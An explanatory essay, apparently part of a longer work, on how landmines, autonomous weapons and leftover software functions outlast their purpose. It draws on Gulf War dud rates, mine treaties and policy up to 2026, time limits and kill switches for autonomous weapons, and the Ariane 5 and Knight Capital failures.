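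Mines can remain even when no live ones do, because a mine that never arms isn't live and can't destroy itself. In tests of the Gator, 99% of the mines survived hitting the ground. Of those, 97% of the antitank mines and 95% of the antipersonnel mines armed. If the 116,770 Gators in the Gulf War had behaved the same way, about 4,000 would have been left intact but unarmed.

A test of the Volcano, another American system, gave similar results. Of 564 mines, 66 failed. Twenty-four of them did not arm, six detonated early, one detonated late, and one was a hazardous dud that could still explode. One in 564 is about 0.18%, or 18 times the official failure rate, though a single mine is weak evidence for any rate.

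The proving-ground figures and the CMS count could therefore both be roughly right, if the official rate covers only mines that armed and then failed, while CMS counted everything it found. This probably explains much of the gap, but it predicts about twice as many antitank duds as antipersonnel ones, and CMS reported the opposite.

Conditions in Kuwait were also harder than on a proving ground. According to Army manuals, scatterable mines become less reliable on sand, slopes, snow, vegetation and hard surfaces, and 5% to 15% come to rest on their edges. Marines in the Gulf found that blowing sand buried surface mines and uncovered buried ones. A later Army study, in July 2000, found that the dud rate of RAAM mines was more than 7% with short timers and more than 10% with long ones.

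### When a dud is still dangerous

A scatterable mine with a flat battery cannot go off in the normal way. If someone pulls its tripwire or drives over it, no current reaches the detonator. But the mine still contains its explosive and detonator, and heat, fire or a hard blow can set off the detonator without electricity.

A dud's danger depends largely on how far the mine got through its life cycle. These mines normally have a safety mechanism that keeps the detonator out of line with the main charge until the mine arms. If the detonator goes off by accident in a mine that never armed, it may fail to set off the main charge. A mine that armed before it failed no longer has this protection.

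Nobody can tell these cases apart just by looking. In one Gator test, an antitank mine did not explode when triggered but activated when someone picked it up and shook it. Former CMS staff told GAO that what they thought were Gator duds had exploded with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, long after the batteries should have died. They guessed that the desert heat was responsible. The staff were recalling these events in interviews about ten years later, and they were not certain what had exploded.

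Bomb-disposal teams therefore treat every dud as dangerous. A Pentagon expert told GAO that teams dealing with Gators wait 22 days, the longest timer setting plus a 50 percent safety margin, and then normally blow up the dud in place from a distance. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch called self-deactivation features "not enough" for this reason, according to The Moscow Times' *US Cites Changing Russian Tactics as Reason for Reversing Landmine Policy* (2024).

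This caution limits how much money expiry can save. If 98% of the mines in a field destroy themselves, almost all the danger is gone, but a team may still have to search every square metre for the other 2%.

The Gulf War evidence shows that there were many duds, but not how many people they hurt. Mines caused 81 of the 1,364 American casualties in the war, and the services attributed none of the 81 to American mines. In many other cases they could not identify the explosive. GAO did not study harm to civilians after the war.

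### How reliable the treaty requires mines to be

Amended Protocol II is a 1996 agreement on mines and booby-traps, attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its Technical Annex requires antipersonnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery to be designed so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 still function as mines after 120 days. If 10% fail to self-destruct, a backup mechanism must disable at least 99% of those mines to meet the 120-day limit.

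These limits came five years after the Gulf War and don't cover antitank mines, which made up most of the 118,000. Applying them to all 118,000 still shows how much the standards and claims differ. The last row uses the Department of Defense's 2020 estimate that an American mine has a 6 in 1 million chance of being active after its set period.

| Rate | What it measures | Number out of 118,000 |
|---|---|---|
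| Protocol limit, 10% | Fail to self-destruct within 30 days | 11,800 |
| Army field manual, 2% to 5% | Fail to self-destruct as intended | 2,360 to 5,900 |
| CMS count, 1.7% | Found intact in one sector | 1,977 |
| Protocol limit, 0.1% | Still work as mines after 120 days | 118 |
| Defense Department claim to GAO, 0.01% | Fail to self-destruct | 12 |
| Defense Department figure from 2020, 0.0006% | Still active after the set period | fewer than 1 |

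The CMS count is well within the first limit. Whether the mines would have met the second is unknown, because nobody measured how many of the 1,977 duds could still have worked as mines after 120 days. If more than 118 (about 6%) could, those duds alone would have exceeded the limit.

The annex's wording is also lenient in two ways. It covers only activated mines, so a mine that never armed isn't counted as a failure, even though a clearance team still has to clear it. The rule also applies to design and construction, so a maker can cite good results from a proving ground even if the mines perform worse in sand.

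### Does a timer make a mine acceptable?

Under American policy, a mine is *persistent* if it lacks self-destruct and self-deactivation features, and *non-persistent* if it has both. For more than twenty years, presidents have disagreed about whether non-persistent antipersonnel mines are acceptable.

In February 2004 George W. Bush's administration announced that the United States would use persistent antipersonnel mines, which do not self-destruct or self-deactivate, only in Korea's demilitarised zone until 2010, and nowhere after that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy*. In 2014 Barack Obama went further and ruled out all antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, including those with self-destruct timers. Donald Trump's administration cancelled that limit in January 2020 and let senior commanders use non-persistent mines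 in exceptional circumstances.

Joe Biden restored the Korean limit in 2022. In late 2024, his administration announced that it would supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes this as a "limited exception" to the administration's rules on transfers.

On 2 December 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued interim rules in a memo announcing that Trump had rescinded Biden's policy. The memo came from the Department of War (2025), as the Defense Department now calls itself. The rules have no geographic limits, and they let regional commanders approve the use of non-persistent mines in major conflicts or other exceptional circumstances. They keep the ban on using persistent mines. All activated mines, including antitank mines and those laid by hand, must be built to self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup, so the requirements cover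 more types of mine than the protocol's numerical limits do.

Hegseth also ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026. On 3 April, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch was still asking what the current policy was.

In March 2026, photographs showed Gator antitank mines scattered across a residential area outside the Iranian city of Shiraz. Experts identified the mines as American, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this appeared to be the first American use in more than two decades. Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth whether anyone had investigated reports of civilian deaths. Even if every timer works, the mines could keep families off their own streets for 15 days.

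The best argument for expiry is a comparison with mines that don't expire. If the 118,000 mines of 1991 had been persistent, almost all those that nobody set off would have stayed in the ground until someone cleared them. Even at the 5% failure rate in the Army's manual, timers would have removed 95% of them. Of the about 350,000 mines that CMS destroyed in its sector, fewer than 2,000 were American self-destructing mines. The Department of War argues similarly in its interim policy that mines which reliably expire in a period suited to the threat "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks".

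Much depends on how reliably these mines destroy themselves. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that the United States last produced them in 1997, and that failure rates at nearly 30 years old are unpredictable and often unknown. Hegseth's interim rules require regular checks on the stockpile, particularly on the self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Those checks would find ageing parts but would not reproduce the impact of a drop onto sand or concrete.

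Self-destruct timers can also encourage armies to lay more mines. If 2% of mines fail to destroy themselves, an army could lay fifty times as many as it would have without timers and leave the same number behind. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army is testing an autonomous version of the Volcano that can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. At the field manual's failure rate, each full load would leave between 19 and 48 mines that had not destroyed themselves.

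Self-destruct timers can also make record-keeping seem less important. In the Gulf War, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, according to an Army review that GAO quotes. American ground troops then moved through Gator minefields they didn't know were there. A timer protects people only if they know where the minefield is and when it is due to expire.

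After the war, the Pentagon's own reviews suggested mines that commanders could turn on and off. More than thirty years later, Hegseth's interim policy encourages the services to buy systems that they can activate remotely against a threat and deactivate "when the threat subsides". A remote switch could match the time a minefield stays active to the time it is needed much more closely than a timer, because someone can turn the minefield off on the day the front moves. But the switch works only if the radio link works and the owner is still there and remembers to use it, so the mines would still need a timer as a backup.

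## Legal limits on how long a weapon may act alone

A naval contact mine is a floating explosive charge that goes off when a ship touches it. Article 1 of *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) forbids unanchored mines unless they are designed to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines have no such time limit, but they must become harmless as soon as they break loose.

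The delegates had a recent example of mines that outlasted a war. Russia and Japan had used mines extensively in their war of 1904 and 1905, according to the background note to *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907* (1907). China had been neutral, but its delegation told the conference that leftover mines had since killed 500 to 600 Chinese sailors and fishermen.

A drifting mine may stay live for as long as its crew keeps control of it and for one hour after that control ends, no matter when the mine entered the water. The limit also restricts where the mine can do harm, because in a two-knot current a mine drifts about 3.7 kilometres in an hour and 89 kilometres in a day.

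Most of the other articles are weaker. For anchored mines, the warring states promise only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time, and no article sets that time. Article 2 forbids mining an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", so a navy with any other aim can avoid the ban. States whose mines do not yet meet the standard must convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. Under Article 7, the convention applies only if every state in the war has joined it. Russia never did, so the convention did not bind the other states in the First World War.

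The legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also does not cover influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure rather than contact. The same history finds that the convention nevertheless shaped customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice. In 1986 the International Court of Justice relied on the convention's principles when it ruled that the United States should have warned shipping about mines in Nicaraguan waters. States have also sometimes followed Article 5, under which each power removes its own mines after a war. The US Navy, for example, spent much of 1919 sweeping the mines it had laid between Scotland and Norway.

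### A ban and a deadline for clearance

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits its members from ever using, making, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel land mines, with or without a timer. Unlike Amended Protocol II, which allows a certain failure rate, the ban does not depend on how well a timer works.

The treaty gives each member ten years to clear the mined land it controls, whoever laid the mines. This improves on the Hague rule for a country such as Syria, where several of the forces that laid mines no longer exist. But members can ask for extensions of up to ten years at a time. Bosnia's first deadline was March 2009, and the other members later moved it to March 2027.

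Five countries near Russia have now left the Mine Ban Treaty, which Russia never joined. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Withdrawal takes six months, so all five were out by late February 2026. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had argued jointly that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed a free choice of weapons. In effect, they were saying that the ban itself had outlived its context, because their countries had accepted it in a safer Europe.

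Opponents reply that governments wrote the treaty with war in mind, and that antipersonnel mines injure both civilians and soldiers. A country that mines its own border leaves its own farmers in danger. At least 22 member states expressed deep concern about the withdrawals.

The war in Ukraine supplies some evidence of the military value of mines, but mostly of anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows. Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, writes that anti-tank mines played a crucial role in stopping Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive. The case for leaving the treaty therefore depends on what antipersonnel mines add, for instance by slowing infantry or deterring soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines. How much they add is a military judgement that the failure of the counter-offensive does not settle.

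Ukraine could not leave in the same way because if a country is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war. This rule prevents governments from dropping the ban when they most want to. On 21 July 2025, Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending its obligations until the end of the war. It argues that it is fighting an invader that uses these mines extensively and has not accepted the ban. Human Rights Watch calls the suspension unlawful because the treaty's prohibitions cannot be waived in wartime, and several member states have formally objected.

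### Time limits for weapons that choose targets

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's main rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2012 version required a weapon to finish its engagements within the time its commander and operator intended, or else to stop or seek new instructions from a person. The 2023 revision added a geographical limit.

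A weapon that obeys this rule can still outlast its purpose, as a 15-day minefield can after the front has moved on. If a commander sends the weapon out on Monday to attack tanks until Friday and a ceasefire begins on Wednesday, it can kill a tank crew on Thursday without violating the directive. A weapon with no radio link can't seek new instructions, so the rule works only as a time limit. The directive also exempts mines, the weapons with the longest record of remaining active after wars end.

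The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed in 2021 that a treaty should ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit how long, over what area and on what scale other autonomous weapons may operate. It argued that the limits are needed because a commander can judge the legality of an attack only if the circumstances stay roughly as expected, and they become less predictable the longer a weapon operates and the larger the area it covers.

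Limiting how long a moving weapon may act also limits the area it can strike. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes could strike anywhere within 50 kilometres of its launch point, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. Halving the time to 15 minutes cuts the area to a quarter, or about 2,000 square kilometres. A land mine stays where it is, so a shorter time limit reduces only the chance that the wrong person arrives while it is live.

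Governments have discussed these ideas for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes Amended Protocol II. In 2023 their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) concluded that states should limit the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's summary, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that people can switch a weapon off in good time "and/or" that it has a built-in way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

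The draft set no maximum time, whereas the Hague convention had set one hour. Its "and/or" wording would also have let a state rely on a remote switch without a timer, even though radio links often fail in war. Another paragraph was stricter. It would have prevented a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, which would presumably have stopped it from extending its own time limit.

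The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after late changes. Austria complained that these changes deleted important paragraphs, according to an automatic transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December wording is therefore a guide to what states were discussing, not to what they adopted. On the group's last day, Turkey stated for the record that human control does not mean constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript.

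The final report covers any combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal effect and without an operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network, the sensor that finds a target, the computer that checks it and the weapon that fires may change from one attack to the next. A time limit for such a network would have to specify which parts it applies to. If it applied only to the launcher, the sensors could keep passing targets to another launcher.

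The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference decides by consensus and that the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Russia argued that existing law is enough, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Pentagon's own directive has included a time limit since 2012, so the US objection is to a treaty more than to the limit. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the outcome, while the Swiss president of the conference called it a significant step forward.

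### Mines with an off switch

Anti-vehicle mines already show what these rules would mean in practice. Sauer, who studies military AI at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, uses the example of the German PARM, a Cold War weapon that stands beside a road and fires an armour-piercing warhead into the side of a passing tank. A thin fibre-optic cable across the road triggers it. A car can cross the cable safely, but a tank presses hard enough to change the light in it or break it. Sauer warns that a heavy lorry with a pebble stuck in its tyre might also set off the weapon. The PARM deactivates itself after a period, but nobody can switch it off sooner.

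Sauer then imagines a successor connected to an encrypted radio network. It would keep the cable and add a camera, a heat sensor and a microphone, and it would fire only if the vehicle weighed as much as a tank and looked, sounded and gave off heat like a particular Russian model. Its owner could turn it off to let friendly troops through, or for good when the fighting ended. This exact mine does not exist, but Sauer says some mines now coming onto the market work in much the same way. He describes networked mines of this kind as a cornerstone of the defensive lines that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland are planning.

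Better sensors could keep the weapon from attacking the lorry, but after a ceasefire it would still correctly identify a tank and fire at it, even if the tank was withdrawing under the agreement. Only the switch or a timer can stop the weapon from attacking after its purpose has ended.

Sauer asks what the mine should do if somebody cuts the radio link, and leaves the question open. If the mine shuts down at once, an enemy with a jammer can open a path through the whole field, but if it stays armed indefinitely, it may never receive an order to stop. A compromise is a *lease*, a permission to act that lapses unless someone renews it. A mine with a 48-hour lease stays armed through brief jamming and shuts down two days after its last valid renewal. The Hague rule of 1907 works the same way, with a lease of one hour.

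A lease also helps when the owner forgets, because the weapon stops unless someone renews the lease. An off switch requires someone to act after a war, when units are disbanding and staff are going home. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, objects that people may have every means of intervening in a weapon's operation without any duty to use them, and warns against a "kill-switch that you'll never touch". A lease can still become a formality if a computer renews every mine's lease automatically.

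### When no order can arrive

Some weapons can't use a lease because they are meant to work without communications. Armies want such weapons because an enemy can jam radio signals or use them to locate the sender. These weapons can't be told that the war is over, so someone must decide before they leave when they will stop, without knowing when peace will come.

A weapon with a receiver needs a way to tell a genuine order from a trick. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant on the Philippine island of Lubang, dismissed leaflets announcing Japan's surrender in 1945 as enemy propaganda. He held out until 1974, when his former commander came in person to relieve him of duty. An enemy could disable a mine that accepted any message to stop, so designers use secret codes. If a defeated army loses or destroys the codes, its mines will reject genuine orders too.

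Flying weapons are less of a problem because their fuel runs out within minutes or hours, although a crash may leave a dangerous dud. The problem is greatest with weapons that lie in wait and use little power, for which a time limit has to take the place of a recall order.

Military planners object that an enemy who knows the limit can wait for it to expire. The timer settings of American scatterable mines are public, so an enemy who finds a field still live on the third day can work out that it has the 15-day setting. If the front doesn't move for a year, the defender would also have to replace a field of 30-day mines about twelve times, perhaps under fire.

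One reply is that minefields are often meant to cause delay, and an attacker who waits 15 days has been delayed by 15 days. The defender can also mix settings or keep them secret, since a law can require a limit without making its length public. With a lease, even the defender doesn't have to decide the final date in advance. These replies work well for a short defence but less well for a long stalemate. Both the objection and the replies are arguments about how an enemy would behave, and the evidence from past wars in the previous sections covers how mines fail, not whether attackers waited for them to expire.

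The number of weapons also matters, and a shorter limit isn't always safer. In a hypothetical example, an army keeps 30,000 weapons active and waiting for targets throughout a 300-day war. It spreads their start times evenly, and 2% of them fail to shut down on time. A *weapon-day* is one day that one weapon stays active after the ceasefire, excluding weapons that fail to shut down.

| Time limit | Weapons used in the war | Failures to shut down | Weapon-days after the ceasefire |
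|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, fixed | 300,000 | 6,000 | 450,000 |
| 2 days, fixed | 4.5 million | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 days, renewable | 30,000 | 600 | 30,000 |

Cutting the fixed limit from 30 days to two makes the working weapons stop much sooner, but the army has to replace them fifteen times as often and so leaves behind fifteen times as many failures. Renewal avoids this because the same weapons stay in use. But it needs a radio link, so weapons built to work without one can use only the options in the first two rows.

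A recall order and a timer together would leave fewer weapons active than either alone, but the same flat battery or cracked circuit board might disable both the receiver and the timer. If 5% of 30,000 weapons miss the order and 2% of timers fail independently, 30 weapons stay active, but that number rises to 300 if a fifth of the weapons that miss the order also have a broken timer.

After a ceasefire, the former enemy also has to believe that the weapons are off. An owner who can switch a mine off by radio may also be able to switch it on again, and the mine looks the same from outside either way. Self-destruction is easier to verify, but it gives up one of the advantages Sauer sees in remote control, which is that the owner can collect and reuse the mine. Networked mines have no post-war casualty records like those for ordinary mines, so any account of how the two sides would handle this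 is conjecture. A ceasefire agreement could at least require each army to hand over the position of every minefield and the latest time its mines should expire. The Hague convention already requires states to hand over the positions of anchored mines they laid off an enemy's coast.

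## Leftover code in Ariane 5 and at Knight Capital

A software function that no longer has a purpose is easy to keep because it only takes up some memory. Programmers loosely call it *dead code*, although it may still run every day without anyone using the results, or sit unused where a stray signal can start it. In 1996 a function that was still running destroyed a European Ariane 5 rocket, and in 2012 one that had sat unused for nine years nearly bankrupted the American stockbroker Knight Capital.

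### A launch-pad calculation in flight

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana, carrying four scientific satellites. About 37 seconds after engine ignition began, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's official report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to a calculation that the rocket did not need.

The rocket steered by an *inertial reference system*, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer that works out which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Before launch, while the rocket stands still on the pad, software has to align the unit by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. After lift-off this method gives meaningless results, because the software treats real movement as sensor error.

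The alignment function nevertheless ran for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had asked for this more than ten years earlier, for older Ariane rockets. On Ariane 4, the unit switched to flight mode nine seconds before the planned ignition, and four seconds later the launcher began steps that took several hours to reset. If controllers halted the countdown between those two moments, they could still launch that day only if they didn't have to repeat the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The engineers therefore kept the function running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control. Controllers used the feature once, in 1989.

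Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. The board presumed they thought it "not wise to make changes" in software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The alignment function did have an expiry, as a scatterable mine does, but its 50-second setting was chosen for a different rocket. Ariane 5's unit entered flight mode three seconds before ignition, so alignment would have ended 47 seconds after ignition. The failure came at 36.7 seconds. A 39-second setting would have turned the function off in time.

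While running, the function calculated the horizontal bias, an indicator of how precise the alignment was. This number rose with the rocket's horizontal speed. The software then converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the value had reached 10,000 on Ariane 4 (an invented figure), it would have been under a third of the limit, but five times that value, 50,000, would have exceeded it.

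The overflow led to the loss of the rocket partly because the specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any software error, so that a backup could take over. But the backup ran the same software and measured the same movements, and it had shut down about a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit then transmitted a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air broke it apart.

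The board blamed a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. A spare unit helps with those, but a design error that stops one unit also stops an identical spare. The board thought the units should have kept sending their best estimate of the rocket's orientation instead of shutting down.

### Who knew the limit, and who knew the flight path

Engineers had checked every operation in the unit's software that could cause an overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four by adding code to handle values that were too large. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because each protection used processing time and the project wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

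*Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) defends that reasoning as correct for Ariane 4's flight path. The conclusion was correct, since the unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches, according to Furniss in Flight International. The analysis behind it is more doubtful, because the board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to study the unprotected variables, or had fully understood what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off.

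The information needed to find the fault was split between different groups. The software's developers could work out the largest number the conversion would accept, and the companies and agencies running the project had Ariane 5's planned path. The companies and agencies agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification, so the supplier was not required to test against it. Several levels of contractor had also approved the decision about which variables to protect. "We are all at fault," said Alain Bensoussan, chairman of the French space agency CNES, in Furniss's report.

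Jézéquel and Meyer think programmers should write such assumptions into the code. In their method, a function begins with a condition its input must satisfy, such as "horizontal bias no greater than the maximum". Anyone who reuses the function then has to check that condition against the new setting. The condition would record part of what *Inverse Reward Design* calls the environment the designer had in mind.

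Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts that a written condition would have saved the rocket. Reviewers who read it would still have needed the flight path to see that Ariane 5 broke it, and the project had deliberately left that out. Garlington also found mistakes in the sample condition that Jézéquel and Meyer published. It checked a whole number, but the software failed earlier, while converting a decimal number into that whole number. It also set no lower limit. The original programmers might have got the condition wrong too, since two experts did so even though they knew what had happened.

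Garlington puts more faith in testing the complete system, and the board's findings support him. The board concluded that engineers would have exposed the fault if they had put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals from an Ariane 5 flight. The project had planned to include real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it replaced them with software stand-ins. One reason was that the units were already considered fully qualified. The other reasons were technical. The board accepted those as valid, but thought a less precise test with the real unit would have been better than a precise test without it.

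Written conditions and full tests would work best together. Testers can use a stated limit to decide what to try, and the board wanted every critical device to come with a list of its operating restrictions. But the list would have helped little, because the people involved had agreed not to look at the new flight path.

### A function that nobody had used since 2003

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, divided each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. This account comes mainly from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

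Until 2003 Knight used a router function called Power Peg, which filled a customer's order by sending out smaller ones. A counter added up the shares as the smaller orders were filled, and Power Peg stopped sending them once the customer's order was complete. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. They did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect that an order was complete. This did no harm for the next seven years because nothing started the function.

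In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old function's *flag*, a yes-or-no marker on each order that determined which code handled it. A "yes" would now start the new code instead of Power Peg.

Reusing a flag is safe only if every machine runs the new code. Knight installed that code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers, so the flag still had its 2003 meaning there. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did.

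This mechanism differs from the one in Ariane 5, where the alignment function was active on every flight and failed when the rocket around it changed. Power Peg was inactive until a signal with a new meaning set it off. Testing the new code would not have revealed the problem, because that code worked properly on the seven servers that had it.

### Forty-five minutes

The first signs came at 8:01 a.m., when orders for early trading reached the router and an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them as they came in. The error would also have meant little to anyone who did not remember Power Peg, a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier.

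Once the market opened, people outside the company could see that something was wrong. The volumes below cover all stocks on the exchange and come from an analysis in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012). The time of the phone call comes from a press report quoted in *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (Slashdot, 2012).

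| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | The first of 97 error emails goes out |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and volume in the first minute is 12% above the recent average |
| 9:32 | In the third minute, volume is 116% above average |
| About 9:35 | Exchange officials phone Knight |
| 9:58 | Volume peaks at about six times the average |
| About 10:15 | Volume is nearly back to average |

Only 212 customer orders reached the defective code. For each one, the server kept sending orders to the exchanges, no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it had no link to pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades for each customer order.

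Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working. This is normally a sensible step after a bad update, but orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes" in its new meaning. The old code responded to that flag by starting Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC does not give a time for this step, so it is unclear whether it caused the peak at 9:58.

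By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Its own trading had moved the prices against it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%. According to The Trade, the exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, so Knight had to unwind nearly all its positions at a loss.

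Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of trading. It survived by selling $400 million of new shares to investors five days later, according to its own filing, published by Mondo Visione. It merged with a rival the following year. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

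### The limit that did not stop anything

The unwanted shares went into an internal account with a position limit of $2 million. That limit should have revealed the fault almost at once, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. If all $6.65 billion passed through the account, its final position was more than 3,000 times the limit.

Enforcing the limits depended on people watching a screen. Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, but the monitoring tool did not show the limits, so staff had to know them by heart. Heavy trading also delayed the tool's figures. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

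An automatic limit would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, if the router had stopped automatically at $100 million, the loss would have been about $7 million. The unwanted position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, a pace that would have reached the limit in about 40 seconds. Trading started slowly, so the stop would have come somewhat later, but at the same position size.

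How soon the stop acts also depends on what triggers it. A limit on losses may act late, since a loss shows up only after prices have moved. A limit on positions acts sooner. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have been faster still, because it could have flagged the first customer order for which the server sent too many orders. The SEC lists this comparison among the controls that Knight lacked. One of Knight's trading groups already used strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

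Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks quoted prices to the market on a Monday morning using test data left over from a weekend disaster drill. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added the test data to a checklist, but did not consider how to stop bad orders from any other system.

After August 2012 the industry debated a *kill switch*, which cuts off a firm's trading at once. Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology* describes one proposal, for exchanges to halt any broker whose trading volume passed a set threshold. Such a halt would not depend on the broker's staff, who are likely to be confused at that moment. On 1 August the exchange had to phone Knight several times before deciding to cut it off, according to the report on Slashdot. Flanagan's (2012) *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*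 reports that exchanges in America and Europe were starting to install such systems by December.

Speakers at an SEC meeting that October wanted several layers of thresholds to prevent a switch from triggering by mistake, according to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*. Their concern was reasonable, because heavy but legitimate trading can look like a fault, and a broker that stops suddenly leaves its customers' orders unfilled. Even so, unnecessary halts of a few minutes would have to be very expensive or very frequent to cost as much as Knight lost.

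Ariane 5 is the better argument against automatic stops, because its inertial units shut down after detecting an error, as specified, and the shutdown destroyed the rocket. A trading program that stops leaves its owner with whatever it has bought so far, but a rocket keeps accelerating after its guidance stops. An automatic stop therefore suits a system that can safely do nothing, and other systems need a simpler fallback, such as using the last valid reading.

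### Is it safer to leave old code alone?

| Check | Ariane 5 | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or disable the old function | Would have prevented the failure | Would have prevented it, if done on all eight servers |
| Test under the new conditions | A simulated Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the overflow | A retest in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter |
| Verify the installation | No help, because the rocket had the intended software | A second person could have found the missed server |
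| Stop automatically at a limit | An automatic stop caused the loss | Would have cut the loss to a small fraction |

Removing the old function would have worked in both cases, but the Ariane engineers had a reason to avoid it, since changing working software can break it. Knight's history supports their concern. Programmers broke Power Peg when they moved the counter in 2005, and the 2012 disaster happened while Knight was trying to delete Power Peg. By then, deleting it also required care because another application was using the counter. If Knight had left the old function alone and given the new code its own flag, the eighth server would probably never have started Power Peg.

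However, code can behave differently even if nobody edits it. The 57 successful launches were good evidence that the alignment software was safe on Ariane 4's flight path, but not on a rocket that gained horizontal speed five times as fast. The engineers therefore needed to test the software for the new rocket as much as if they had edited it. The board asked them to reverse their assumption and treat software as faulty until the best available methods showed it to be correct.

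The best time to remove a function is usually when its owner stops using it. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 and could have deleted it then with no deadline, before another application needed the counter or the flag had a second meaning. After that, nobody had a particular reason to think about it, and AI agents are forgotten for the same reason.

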